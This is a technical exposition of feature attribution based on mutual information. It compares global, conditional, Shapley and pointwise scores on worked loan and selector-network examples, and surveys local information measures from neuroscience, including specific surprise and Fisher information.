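# Global and Local Feature Attribution from the Mutual Information Between a Network's Inputs and Its Predictions

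## Feature attribution and mutual information

Feature attribution assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a number for its importance to the model's prediction. A feature may be a pixel of an image, a word of a text or a column of a table. One way to compute these numbers is to use mutual information, a quantity from information theory, to measure how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the prediction. Because mutual information is an average over all the inputs the model might receive, it is poorly suited to explaining a particular prediction.

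Attribution is useful in practice because a model can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from medical diagnosis. Tissue images contain artefacts of image quality or annotation that are unrelated to the disease but happen to accompany it in a limited data set. A model may learn to rely on these artefacts, and an attribution that highlights them can expose the fault before anyone uses the model on patients.

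### What a trained network computes

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one or more numbers. Samek and colleagues describe a deep network as a chain of layers that each apply a linear transformation and then a nonlinear function to every resulting number. In the linear step, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a constant. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed.

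A common choice for the nonlinear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1. For the inputs 3 and 1, the linear step gives 4, so the unit outputs 4. For the inputs 1 and 3, it gives −2, so the unit outputs 0. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) points out that a network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and that within each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The weights differ from region to region, so a feature can have a large weight in one region and a weight of zero in the next.

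The last layer of a classification network outputs a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the user wants to know which features mattered, and by how much. The answer is a list with one number for each feature. Samek and colleagues give the example of a two-layer network that predicts the strength of concrete from its composition and age. For one sample, the network predicts low strength. The attribution assigns negative contributions to the low cement content and below-average age, and a positive contribution to the large quantity of blast furnace slag, which partly offsets them. Each contribution is a linear approximation,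 calculated by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the feature by the feature's distance from a reference value.

Other methods define importance differently, and their results conflict. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would score 1). Sarpong and Commey cite this comparison and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as whether a score describes the model as a whole or its behaviour on a single input.

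### The global and the local question

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, consider both global and local feature attribution for the same network. A global score measures how much information each input feature contains about the output when the input varies over the whole data distribution, the probability distribution from which the model's inputs come (in practice, a data set stands in for it). A local score measures how much information each feature contains about the output in the neighbourhood of a specific input, so it also requires a definition of that neighbourhood.

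A feature's global and local importance can differ. Suppose a bank's loan model reads three columns: whether the applicant is self-employed, has low debts, and has had a steady income. It approves employees exactly when their debts are low, and self-employed applicants exactly when their income has been steady. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, the income column doesn't affect nine decisions in ten, so its global score is small. Yet it is the only financial detail that a self-employed applicant needs to hear about when asking why they were refused.

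The same distinction between global and local importance appears in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), which concerns scientific models that estimate the abundances of molecules from a spectrum. The paper defines global importance as independent of any observation and local importance as relative to the prediction for a single observation. In its example, an estimate of carbon dioxide depends mainly on the measurement at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres. The uncertainty of that measurement then limits how far a scientist can trust the estimate. A ranking of wavelengths over all spectra would not show this limit for an individual estimate.

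With real data, a feature's importance can vary gradually. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, examined a model of demand for shared bicycles and found that the importance of temperature and of humidity changes substantially during the day, though each has a single global score. They also note that quite different local patterns can have the same average. A feature that matters moderately everywhere may receive the same global score as one that matters greatly in a few places, so the score alone does not reveal the local pattern.

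### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty with probabilities. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, define the information in an outcome of probability p as log₂(1/p), so that each halving of the remaining probability counts as one bit. An outcome of probability ¼ carries 2 bits. The entropy of a variable Y is the average of this quantity over its outcomes:

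H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. If the logarithm is natural instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Shannon introduced this definition in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, when X is known. Shannon defined it in two steps: find the entropy of Y for each value of X, then average these entropies, weighting each by the probability of that value. Mutual information is the reduction:

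I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The loan model supplies a calculation. Let half of all applicants have low debts and half have steady incomes, with the three columns independent of one another. The model then approves half of all applicants, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Among applicants with steady incomes it approves every self-employed person and half of the employees, which makes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Among those with unsteady incomes it approves 0.45. Either way the remaining entropy is

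0.55 log₂(1/0.55) + 0.45 log₂(1/0.45) ≈ 0.993 bits,

and the mutual information between the income column and the decision is about 0.007 bits. The same steps for the debt column, where the approval rates are 0.95 and 0.05, give about 0.71 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Among the self-employed alone the order reverses: the income column carries the full bit and the debt column nothing.

Another route to the same number goes through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q:

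D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂ (P(z)/Q(z)).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging P and Q generally changes its value. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, write mutual information as the divergence between the actual joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

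I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

In the loan example, if income and approval were independent, each of their four combinations would have probability 0.25. The actual probabilities are 0.275 each for "steady and approved" and "unsteady and refused", and 0.225 each for the other two. The formula then gives 0.55 log₂ 1.1 + 0.45 log₂ 0.9, which is again about 0.007 bits.

Mutual information has several properties that make it attractive as an importance score. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either. Pinkard and Waller note that it captures any form of dependence, whereas correlation captures only linear relationships. It also applies to sets of features, and a set can carry more information than its members do separately. For example, if Y is 1 exactly when two independent fair bits differ, each bit alone has zero mutual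 information with Y, but the pair has one bit.

The definition limits what the score can show. Mutual information has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a feature that raises a loan applicant's chances from one that lowers them, whereas the contributions in the concrete example can. It also cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only associated with the output. If the bank's model never reads an applicant's postcode, but postcode is associated with debt, then postcode has positive mutual information with the decision. Whether that counts as an error depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer. Amoukou and Brunel hold that an attribution should give no importance to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends statistically on features that do. Under this standard, the postcode may still receive some importance.

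### The prediction as the second variable

Throughout, Y stands for the model's prediction, not the true answer, because attribution is meant to explain the model, including its faults. A feature may predict loan repayment very well and still have no mutual information with the output of a model that doesn't use it, while a model may depend heavily on a feature that is useless for predicting repayment. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) doesn't use information theory, but it also explains the model's output without using true labels, so its method works even on inputs whose correct answer is unknown.

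Chen and colleagues treat the prediction Y as a class drawn at random according to the probabilities that the model outputs for x. If those probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, knowing the whole input still leaves about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about Y. This uncertainty comes from the model's output probabilities, so no choice of features can remove it.

Deng and colleagues instead set Y = Φ(X), where Φ is the network, so the input fixes Y completely. This is simple when the output has a finite number of values, but a logit can take a continuum of them. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the mutual information of a variable with itself equals its entropy if the variable is discrete and is infinite otherwise. Since the input determines the logit exactly, the whole input has infinite mutual information with a logit that varies continuously. Specifying a real number exactly takes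 infinitely many bits. The information from a single feature may still be finite, because the other features also vary and the single feature then doesn't determine the logit exactly. Getting a finite value for the whole input requires rounding the logit, adding noise to it, or using a randomly drawn class instead.

### The selector network

The loan model has a skeleton small enough to work through by hand. The selector network takes three independent fair bits, X₁, X₂ and X₃. Its output Y equals X₂ when X₁ = 1 and X₃ when X₁ = 0, so X₁ plays the part of the employment column and the other two bits are the columns between which it chooses. Two ReLU units are enough to build it:

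A = max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1), B = max(0, X₃ − X₁), Y = A + B.

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row has probability ⅛, and Y is 1 in four of the eight, so Y is a fair bit with an entropy of 1 bit. Every variable is discrete, so the difficulty with continuous logits does not arise. Changing X₃ never alters the output when X₁ is 1, and changing X₂ never alters it when X₁ is 0.

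Functions of this type are a standard test for local methods. Amoukou and Brunel use one in which the sign of a sixth feature determines whether the output is a weighted sum of features 1 and 2 or of features 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues built a similar but noisier function with ten features, where the first feature determines which of two groups of four features generates the response.

### Kinds of evidence

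Some claims about these scores can be proved, such as what a formula averages over or when two definitions coincide. Such a proof holds for every network that meets its assumptions, but it does not show whether anyone can estimate the scores well from a limited sample.

Experimenters can test an estimate on constructed data because they chose the function and know the answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, calculate their local score exactly for known models and measure the squared error of several estimators against it. A low error shows that an estimator recovers the score as defined, but not that the score matches what a user means by importance. Amoukou and Brunel observe that importance has no ground truth in general, because there are several competing definitions. Switch functions avoid part of this difficulty, since the formula shows which branch produces the output for a given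 input.

For a network trained on photographs or film reviews, no formula lists the features that matter, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Chen and colleagues supplemented their numerical measures with human evaluation on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Deng and colleagues checked whether an attribution changes when they ask about a different class. A heatmap that stays the same for every class fails this test because it cannot explain the choice between classes, but one that changes may still highlight the wrong pixels.

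## Why mutual information scores average over the data

Mutual information is an expected value, so computing it requires a probability distribution over inputs as well as the network. Beraha, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Selection via Mutual Information*, write I(X;Y) as the average KL divergence of p(Y|X) from p(Y). For a single feature Xᵢ with discrete values, this is

I(Xᵢ;Y) = Σ p(xᵢ) Σ p(y|xᵢ) log₂ [p(y|xᵢ) / p(y)].

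The inner sum, over y, measures how far the value xᵢ shifts the distribution of the prediction. The outer sum averages these shifts over the feature's values.

### Where the data distribution enters

The data distribution enters the formula in three places. The weights p(xᵢ) are the frequencies of the feature's values. The baseline p(y) is the frequency of each prediction over all inputs. The term p(y|xᵢ) contains a less obvious average. A network needs a complete input, so it has no prediction for "X₃ = 0" alone. The formula obtains one by averaging over all the other features, written x₋ᵢ, according to how often each combination of them accompanies xᵢ:

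p(y|xᵢ) = Σ p(x₋ᵢ|xᵢ) p(y|xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

In the selector network, four of the eight rows have X₃ = 0, and the output is 1 in one of them, so p(Y=1|X₃=0) = ¼. The baseline is ½, so the inner sum is 0.75 log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.189 bits. By symmetry, X₃ = 1 gives the same value, so I(X₃;Y) is also 0.189 bits. X₃ has no effect on the output for the input (1, 1, 0), but the probability ¼ is an average over all four inputs with X₃ = 0, including some where X₃ decides the output. Pointwise scores remove only the outer average, so they still mix these inputs.

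Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use mutual information to score the connections between a network's units. They acknowledge the limitation, calling the resulting explanations global because the measure averages across all samples.

The features of the same network can therefore have different scores on different data. The loan model is the selector network with X₁ = 1 (an employee) in nine cases out of ten instead of five. This change alone lowers the score of X₃ from 0.189 to 0.007 bits and raises that of X₂ from 0.189 to 0.71 bits. If the bank tested the model only on applicants with low debts and steady incomes, the model would approve everyone, so the baseline p(approved) would be 1 and every feature would score zero.

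### Marginal, conditional and Shapley scores

I(Xᵢ;Y) is a marginal score: it considers one feature without knowledge of the others. Two alternatives take the other features into account. On the selector network the three scores, in bits, are:

| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, I(Xᵢ;Y) | 0 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Conditional, I(Xᵢ;Y\|X₋ᵢ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share of I(X;Y) | 0.270 | 0.365 | 0.365 |

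X₁ selects which branch the network takes, but its marginal score is zero because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on either branch. A marginal score of zero therefore doesn't mean that the network ignores the feature.

The conditional score is the information a feature adds when all the others are already known. In a deterministic network it equals H(Y|X₋ᵢ), the uncertainty about the output that remains without the feature. If X₂ and X₃ agree, the output is already certain and X₁ adds nothing. If they differ, X₁ determines the output and adds 1 bit. Each case occurs half the time, so the score for X₁ is 0.5 bits. X₂ also scores 0.5, because it adds 1 bit when X₁ = 1 and nothing when X₁ = 0. The conditional score is therefore also an average over the data, and no individual case has the value 0.5.

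The whole input carries 1 bit about the output, but the conditional scores add up to 1.5 bits and the marginal scores to 0.38. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the total exactly among the features. To compute them, we reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the information it adds. In the order X₂, X₁, X₃, the credits are 0.189, 0.311 and 0.5 bits. In the order X₁, X₂, X₃, they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all six orders.

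A Shapley share is harder to interpret than the other two scores. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) recounts a criticism by Verdinelli and Wasserman that the size of a Shapley value corresponds to no tangible property, because it combines so many different comparisons. For instance, X₁'s share is 0.270 bits, but X₁ does not add that amount in any particular order.

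SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Explanations), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides a model's predictive performance in this way. Sarpong and Commey define the value of a set S of features as the negative of the model's expected loss when the features in S keep their actual values and substitutes replace the rest. Suppose the loss is the logarithmic loss log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and the prediction from S is the exact conditional probability. The expected loss is then H(Y|X_S), and its reduction from the loss with no features is H(Y) − H(Y|X_S) = I(X_S;Y). SAGE ordinarily takes Y to be the true answer, so it measures contributions to accuracy. Replacing the true answer with the model's own output makes it a score for the prediction.

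Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, published a normalised version of the conditional score in October 2026. For each feature they choose a small set of related features, which they call its neighbourhood (these are columns of the data, not nearby inputs). U is the information the feature adds to that set, and J is the information that the feature and the set carry together. The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio is

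MCIR = 2U / (U + J).

The ratio is 0 when the feature adds nothing to its neighbours, and 1 when the feature adds something and the neighbours alone carry no information. On the selector network, using both other features as neighbours gives every feature a score of 2 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67. If X₁ is the only neighbour of X₂, then U and J are both 0.5 and X₂ scores 1, even though it determines only half of the outputs. Readers therefore need to know which neighbours were used to interpret the ratio. Sengupta and colleagues caution that scores from different data sets are not equivalent just because they all range from 0 to 1. In their experiments, the method had its clearest advantage when they added near-duplicate features to the data, while comparisons on real data gave mixed results.

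### Association and use

A feature that the network ignores, such as the postcode in the loan example, can still have a high marginal score. Let Y = X₁, and let X₂ be a second feature whose correlation with X₁ is 0.8. If both features are Gaussian, their mutual information depends only on their correlation ρ and equals −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), so the ignored feature X₂ has 0.74 bits of information about the output. This happens because p(y|x₂) averages over the values of X₁ that occur with x₂ in the data, and high values of X₂ usually occur with high values of X₁, which produce high outputs.

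A version with fair bits lets us compare all three scores. Two fair bits with a correlation of 0.8 agree 90% of the time.

| Relation between the bits | Score | X₁ (used) | X₂ (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree 90% of the time | Marginal | 1 | 0.53 |
| | Conditional | 0.47 | 0 |
| | Shapley | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Always agree | Marginal | 1 | 1 |
| | Conditional | 0 | 0 |
| | Shapley | 0.5 | 0.5 |

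Only the conditional score gives the ignored feature zero in the first case. In the second case, it gives zero to both the ignored feature and the one the network uses, because neither copy adds information beyond what the other provides.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues found the same effect with SAGE. They simulated two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.6 and an output proportional to only one of them. With 10,000 samples and 100 repetitions, SAGE still gave the irrelevant feature a clearly non-zero importance. They propose that, at a minimum, a score should be zero exactly when the feature and the output are independent given all the other features. Unlike Shapley values, conditional mutual information meets this requirement. They rule out copied features by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others.

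How much credit correlated features should receive depends on what the scores are for. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry largely the same information. Someone looking for each feature's unique contribution would discount both, but someone who only wants good predictors might not.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are exact copies and the network uses only X₁. No score based on the data distribution alone can identify which copy the network uses. Running the network with different values of X₂ while holding X₁ fixed shows that it doesn't use X₂, because the output doesn't change. This test may use combinations of values that never occur in the data.

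### Infinite information

In the Gaussian example, X₂ scores 0.74 bits, but X₁ has an infinite score because it determines the output exactly. The whole input has an infinite score for a continuous logit for the same reason. If we divide the range of the output into m intervals of equal probability, the input determines which interval the output falls in, so it carries log₂ m bits about the interval. It carries at least as much about the exact output, because rounding cannot create information. This holds for every m, so the score is infinite.

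Treating the data set as a finite list of inputs doesn't solve the problem. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that networks with strictly increasing activation functions almost always map distinct inputs to distinct internal values. When 4,096 equally likely inputs all map to distinct values in a hidden layer, the mutual information between the input and that layer is 12 bits, whatever the network has learned.

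Infinite mutual information affects the conditional and Shapley feature scores most. Take Y = X₁ + 0.1X₂ with independent standard Gaussian features. The marginal scores are finite, at 3.33 bits for X₁ and 0.007 bits for X₂. But given one feature, the other determines Y exactly, so both conditional scores and both Shapley shares are infinite. MCIR is undefined here because Sengupta and colleagues assume that the information is finite.

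Adding Gaussian noise to the output makes the conditional scores finite, but they then depend on the amount of noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | X₁ (bits) | X₂ (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 3.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 6.64 | 1.5 |

The network is the same in every row, and X₁ always has ten times the weight of X₂, but their scores get closer as the noise decreases. The noise level therefore has to be chosen for some external reason. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) justifies noise as representing the finite precision with which people measure features. Goldfeld and colleagues add noise inside the network and prefer a level that gives good performance on held-out data. In their test on handwritten digits, the network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 2,200 with 0.5. They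 sometimes choose more noise than would be best for performance, because estimating the information takes more samples when there is less noise.

Rounding the output into bins has a similar drawback. With m bins for each of d units, the information cannot exceed d log m, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) explains, so ten bins for one logit allow at most 3.3 bits. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes how most outputs fall into a single bin, and the estimate is close to zero, when the outputs form separate clusters and the bins are wider than the gaps between them. The information can be calculated exactly for networks that store their values at low precision, because they have a limited number of internal states. The rounding is then part of the network, not a choice made for the explanation.

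Using a randomly drawn class also keeps the information finite, but the information then depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives logits of 2 and 0 for half of its inputs and 0 and 2 for the other half. The mutual information between the input and the drawn class is 0.47 bits. Doubling every logit raises it to 0.87 bits, even though the most probable class stays the same for every input.

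*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) replaces mutual information with a quantity that remains finite. This quantity is based on the entropy of the output and the average logarithm of how much the network locally stretches its input. Cvitkovic and Koliander designed it for training networks, not for scoring features, and it still averages over the data.

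### Estimating the scores from samples

Estimating these scores by counting works only when each combination of values occurs often in the sample. If every applicant in a sample has a different income, each income appears with only one loan decision, so a frequency table will show income determining the decision completely.

The marginal score is the easiest to estimate because it involves only one feature and the output. A conditional score involves every feature, and exact Shapley shares require the information of every subset of features, or about a million subsets for 20 features. MCIR makes estimation easier by using small neighbourhoods, but its ratio becomes unstable when the total information, U + J, is small. Sengupta and colleagues prove that if the estimates of U and J are each within δ of the truth, and δ is at most a quarter of U + J, the estimated score is within 8δ/(U + J)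 of the true score. For the selector network with both neighbours, errors of 0.05 bits could move the score of 0.67 by as much as 0.27.

A common way to estimate I(X_S;Y) is to train a second model, q, to predict Y from a subset of the features, X_S. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2016) uses the fact that the average of log [q(y|x_S) / p(y)] never exceeds I(X_S;Y), and equals it only when q gives the exact probabilities of Y given X_S. A poor second model therefore makes a set of features look less informative than it is.

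Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested several families of estimators on synthetic data and on images with known mutual information, and each family outperformed the others in some settings. They also identify obstacles inherent to the problem. One is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information, which makes large values the hardest to establish.

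Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained a network to estimate mutual information directly from samples, using 625,000 synthetic distributions whose mutual information was known. In tests with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions, its squared error was about a tenth of KSG's on types of distribution it had seen in training, and about a fifth on new types. KSG is a standard estimator based on distances between neighbouring samples, and its estimates levelled off as the true value rose. The learned estimator is not guaranteed to approach the true value as the sample grows, and its accuracy fell on new types of distribution with more dimensions than it had seen in training.

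Guaranteeing an estimate's accuracy can take an impractical amount of data. For one of their noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues calculated from a worst-case theorem that they would need 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats. In practice, their estimates stopped changing at about 4 million samples.

### What global scores are good for

Choosing which features to collect or keep is a decision about a whole population, so an average over the data suits it. Here Y is usually the true answer. Beraha and colleagues prove that if Y always lies between −B and B, removing a set of features raises the lowest achievable mean squared error by at most 2B² times the mutual information, in nats, between those features and Y given the remaining features. For the selector network, the bound for removing X₁ is 0.69, and the actual increase is 0.125. The bound applies to an ideal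 predictor and can fail for a simpler one. If X₂ is the exponential of X₁, each determines the other, so both have a conditional score of zero, but a linear model may need both.

Ranking features by their marginal scores is less reliable. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, this ranking would have chosen features 1, 4 and 5. Their method, which considers features together, chose 1, 2 and 3, the three that directly generated the rest of the data. Shapley scores do not always solve this problem. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the features with suitable Shapley properties do not form the best subset.

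In an audit, a regulator who wants to know whether loan decisions differ between postcodes needs the marginal score, even if the postcode is not an input to the model, because the regulator is concerned with the association itself. A developer who wants to know whether the model uses the postcode needs a conditional score or a direct test. Both scores can compare columns in different units, since mutual information does not change when someone converts income from pounds to dollars or takes its logarithm.

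Global scores can also reveal shortcuts, such as artefacts in tissue images that happen to accompany a disease. A high marginal score for an artefact is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model relies on the artefact, because the model may be using the diseased tissue in the same images. Rare shortcuts are easy to miss because their scores are limited by their entropy. An artefact present in 1% of images has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so neither its marginal nor its conditional score can exceed that value, even if it determines the prediction whenever it appears.

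## Dividing an average score among single inputs

A pathologist who finds a rare artefact in one tissue image needs a score for that image, not an average over all images. The obvious way to get one is to drop the outer average from the mutual information formula and keep only the term for that image.

### Pointwise information

Mutual information is the average of a logarithm. For one feature value xᵢ and one output y, this logarithm is the pointwise information:

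i(xᵢ;y) = log₂ [p(y|xᵢ) / p(y)].

The score for a single input is positive if the feature value makes the output more likely than its baseline frequency, and negative if it makes the output less likely.

For the input (1, 1, 0), the selector network outputs 1, and the baseline p(Y=1) is ½. Half of the inputs with X₁ = 1 give an output of 1, as do three quarters of those with X₂ = 1 and a quarter of those with X₃ = 0. Dividing each fraction by the baseline and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the pointwise information, which is log₂ 1 = 0 for X₁, log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 for X₂ and log₂ 0.5 = −1 for X₃. The table compares this input with one that differs only in X₃.

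| Input | Output | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | +0.585 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | +0.585 | +0.585 |

In both rows X₁ = 1, so the network's output equals X₂ and does not depend on X₃. Yet X₃ has the largest score in magnitude in the first row, and its score changes sign in the second. The −1 correctly describes the population, where an output of 1 is half as common among inputs with X₃ = 0 as it is overall. But that frequency comes mostly from inputs other than the one being explained.

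Conditioning on the other features removes some of this mixing. The ratio becomes p(y|x) / p(y|x₋ᵢ), and the scores for (1, 1, 0) become 1, 1 and 0 bits. These match the network's behaviour, since changing X₁ or X₂ alone would change the output and changing X₃ would not.

The conditional ratio still depends on how common the alternative values are. In the loan model, where nine applicants in ten are employees, employment status (X₁) scores log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits for an employee with low debts and unsteady income. It scores log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits for a self-employed applicant with the same finances, even though changing employment status would reverse the decision in both cases. The conditional ratio also has the same faults as the conditional global score, since it is zero for inputs that are exact copies of each other and infinite for a continuous logit.

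### Four measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask which stimuli a neuron encodes well. They can measure the mutual information between a stimulus X and the neuron's response R, but this is an average over stimuli. In feature attribution, the network's input takes the place of the stimulus and its prediction takes the place of the response. A neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus, so a score for the stimulus has to average over responses. Four such scores all average to I(X;R):

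| Measure | Score for the stimulus x |
|---|---|
| Specific surprise | D(p(R\|x) ‖ p(R)) |
| Specific information | H(R) − H(R\|x) |
| Stimulus-specific information | H(X) − average of H(X\|R=r) over responses to x |
| Coordinate-invariant version | average of D(p(X\|R=r) ‖ p(X)) over responses to x |

In *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, Bezzi (2006) credits specific surprise to Fano (1961), specific information to DeWeese and Meister (1999), and stimulus-specific information to Butts (2003). Kostal and D'Onofrio proposed the coordinate-invariant version in 2018, according to Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025) in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*.

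Specific surprise is the average pointwise information over the responses to x, and is large when those responses are unusual. Specific information is large when the responses to x are predictable. Stimulus-specific information is large when the responses to x leave an observer with little uncertainty about the stimulus. The coordinate-invariant version measures how far the responses shift an observer's beliefs about the stimulus, and does not depend on the units used for the stimulus.

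The measures can differ even in sign. Suppose a model approves one applicant in ten overall but gives a borderline applicant an approval probability of ½, with each decision drawn at random from the model's probabilities. The specific surprise for this applicant is 0.74 bits, because ½ is far from the overall rate. The specific information is 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits, because the decision is harder to predict for this applicant than for applicants in general.

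Bezzi gives a similar example with a place cell, a neuron that fires when an animal is in a particular location. The model cell fires at a variable rate in that location and is silent elsewhere. Specific information ranks the cell's preferred location as the least informative, while specific surprise and stimulus-specific information rank it as the most informative.

Noise can also change which stimulus scores highest. Many neurons have a bell-shaped tuning curve, a graph of the average response against the stimulus. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006), the stimulus with the highest stimulus-specific information moves from the slope of this curve to its peak as the neuron becomes noisier.

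Requiring a score to average to the mutual information leaves infinitely many choices, because any weighted sum of specific surprise and specific information meets the requirement if the weights add up to 1. Bezzi, Samengo and colleagues (2002), in *Measuring information spatial densities*, point out that the two measures can differ so much that a weighted sum can produce any result. For the borderline applicant, suitable weights would give any number of bits, positive or negative.

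Requiring scores to be non-negative narrows the choice but leaves more than one decomposition. Specific surprise is never negative, and neither is the coordinate-invariant version, because it is an average of KL divergences. Yet Bezzi, citing a proof by DeWeese and Meister, writes that specific surprise is the only positive decomposition, and *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) reports the same result.

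Among scores computed only from p(R|x) and p(R), specific surprise is the only one that is never negative. Any other such score differs from it by a term linear in the difference between the two distributions. When that difference is small, specific surprise is proportional to its square, so the linear term outweighs it and makes some scores negative. This argument does not apply to scores that use more of the joint distribution of stimulus and response.

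### Axioms for a local score

Laquitaine and colleagues narrow the choice with five axioms. The first four apply to the score I(x) of a whole input:

- **Completeness:** the average of I(x) over the data is the mutual information.
- **Locality:** changing the data or the responses near one input has a vanishing effect on the scores of distant inputs.
- **Positivity:** I(x) is never negative.
- **Additivity:** the score for two responses together is the score for one plus the score that the other adds once the first is known.

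The fifth, insensitivity to irrelevant features, applies when I(x) is divided among features. It requires a feature that is independent of the response to score zero at every input.

The four older measures fail locality because they contain p(R) or p(X|R), which depend on every input. In the loan model, an approved employee scores 1 bit on all four measures. If the bank changes the model to refuse all self-employed applicants but treat employees exactly as before, the overall approval rate falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The same employee's specific surprise and coordinate-invariant score both rise to 1.15 bits, specific information falls to 0.99 bits, and stimulus-specific information rises to 1.47 bits.

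The formal axiom covers only inputs with an unbounded range, such as real numbers. If two joint distributions of inputs and responses are identical outside a ball around some point, the scores they produce for an input must become arbitrarily close as that input moves away from the ball. The axiom requires a notion of distance, which is why Laquitaine and colleagues say no score can both satisfy locality and remain unchanged under every invertible transformation of the input.

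Positivity and additivity together imply that processing a response cannot increase the score of any input. Let R′ be computed from R. Once R is known, R′ adds no information on average, and since no score is negative, R′ adds none for any input. The score for both responses together therefore equals the score for R. This joint score is also at least as large as the score for R′, so the score for R′ cannot exceed the score for R. Laquitaine and colleagues tested this by replacing a model neuron's response r with its absolute value. Specific information and stimulus-specific information rose for some stimuli, even though taking the absolute value destroys information.

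Additivity here applies only to responses. Bezzi shows that specific surprise and stimulus-specific information are additive for responses but not for parts of the stimulus, such as its colour and shape. Feature attribution divides the input, so it needs a separate rule for assigning information to features.

### A local score from Fisher information

The measure that Laquitaine and colleagues propose starts from Fisher information, which describes how quickly the distribution of responses changes as the input moves. For a single number x, it is

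J(x) = E[(d/dx log p(R|x))²],

where the average is over responses to x. If the response is f(x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then J(x) = f′(x)²/σ², so steep parts of the tuning curve have the highest values.

Fisher information is local, but its average does not equal the mutual information. Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, compare a bell-shaped tuning curve with one that always rises and is as steep as the first at every point. The two curves have identical Fisher information, but the rising one carries more mutual information because only its responses distinguish stimuli on one side of the centre from those on the other.

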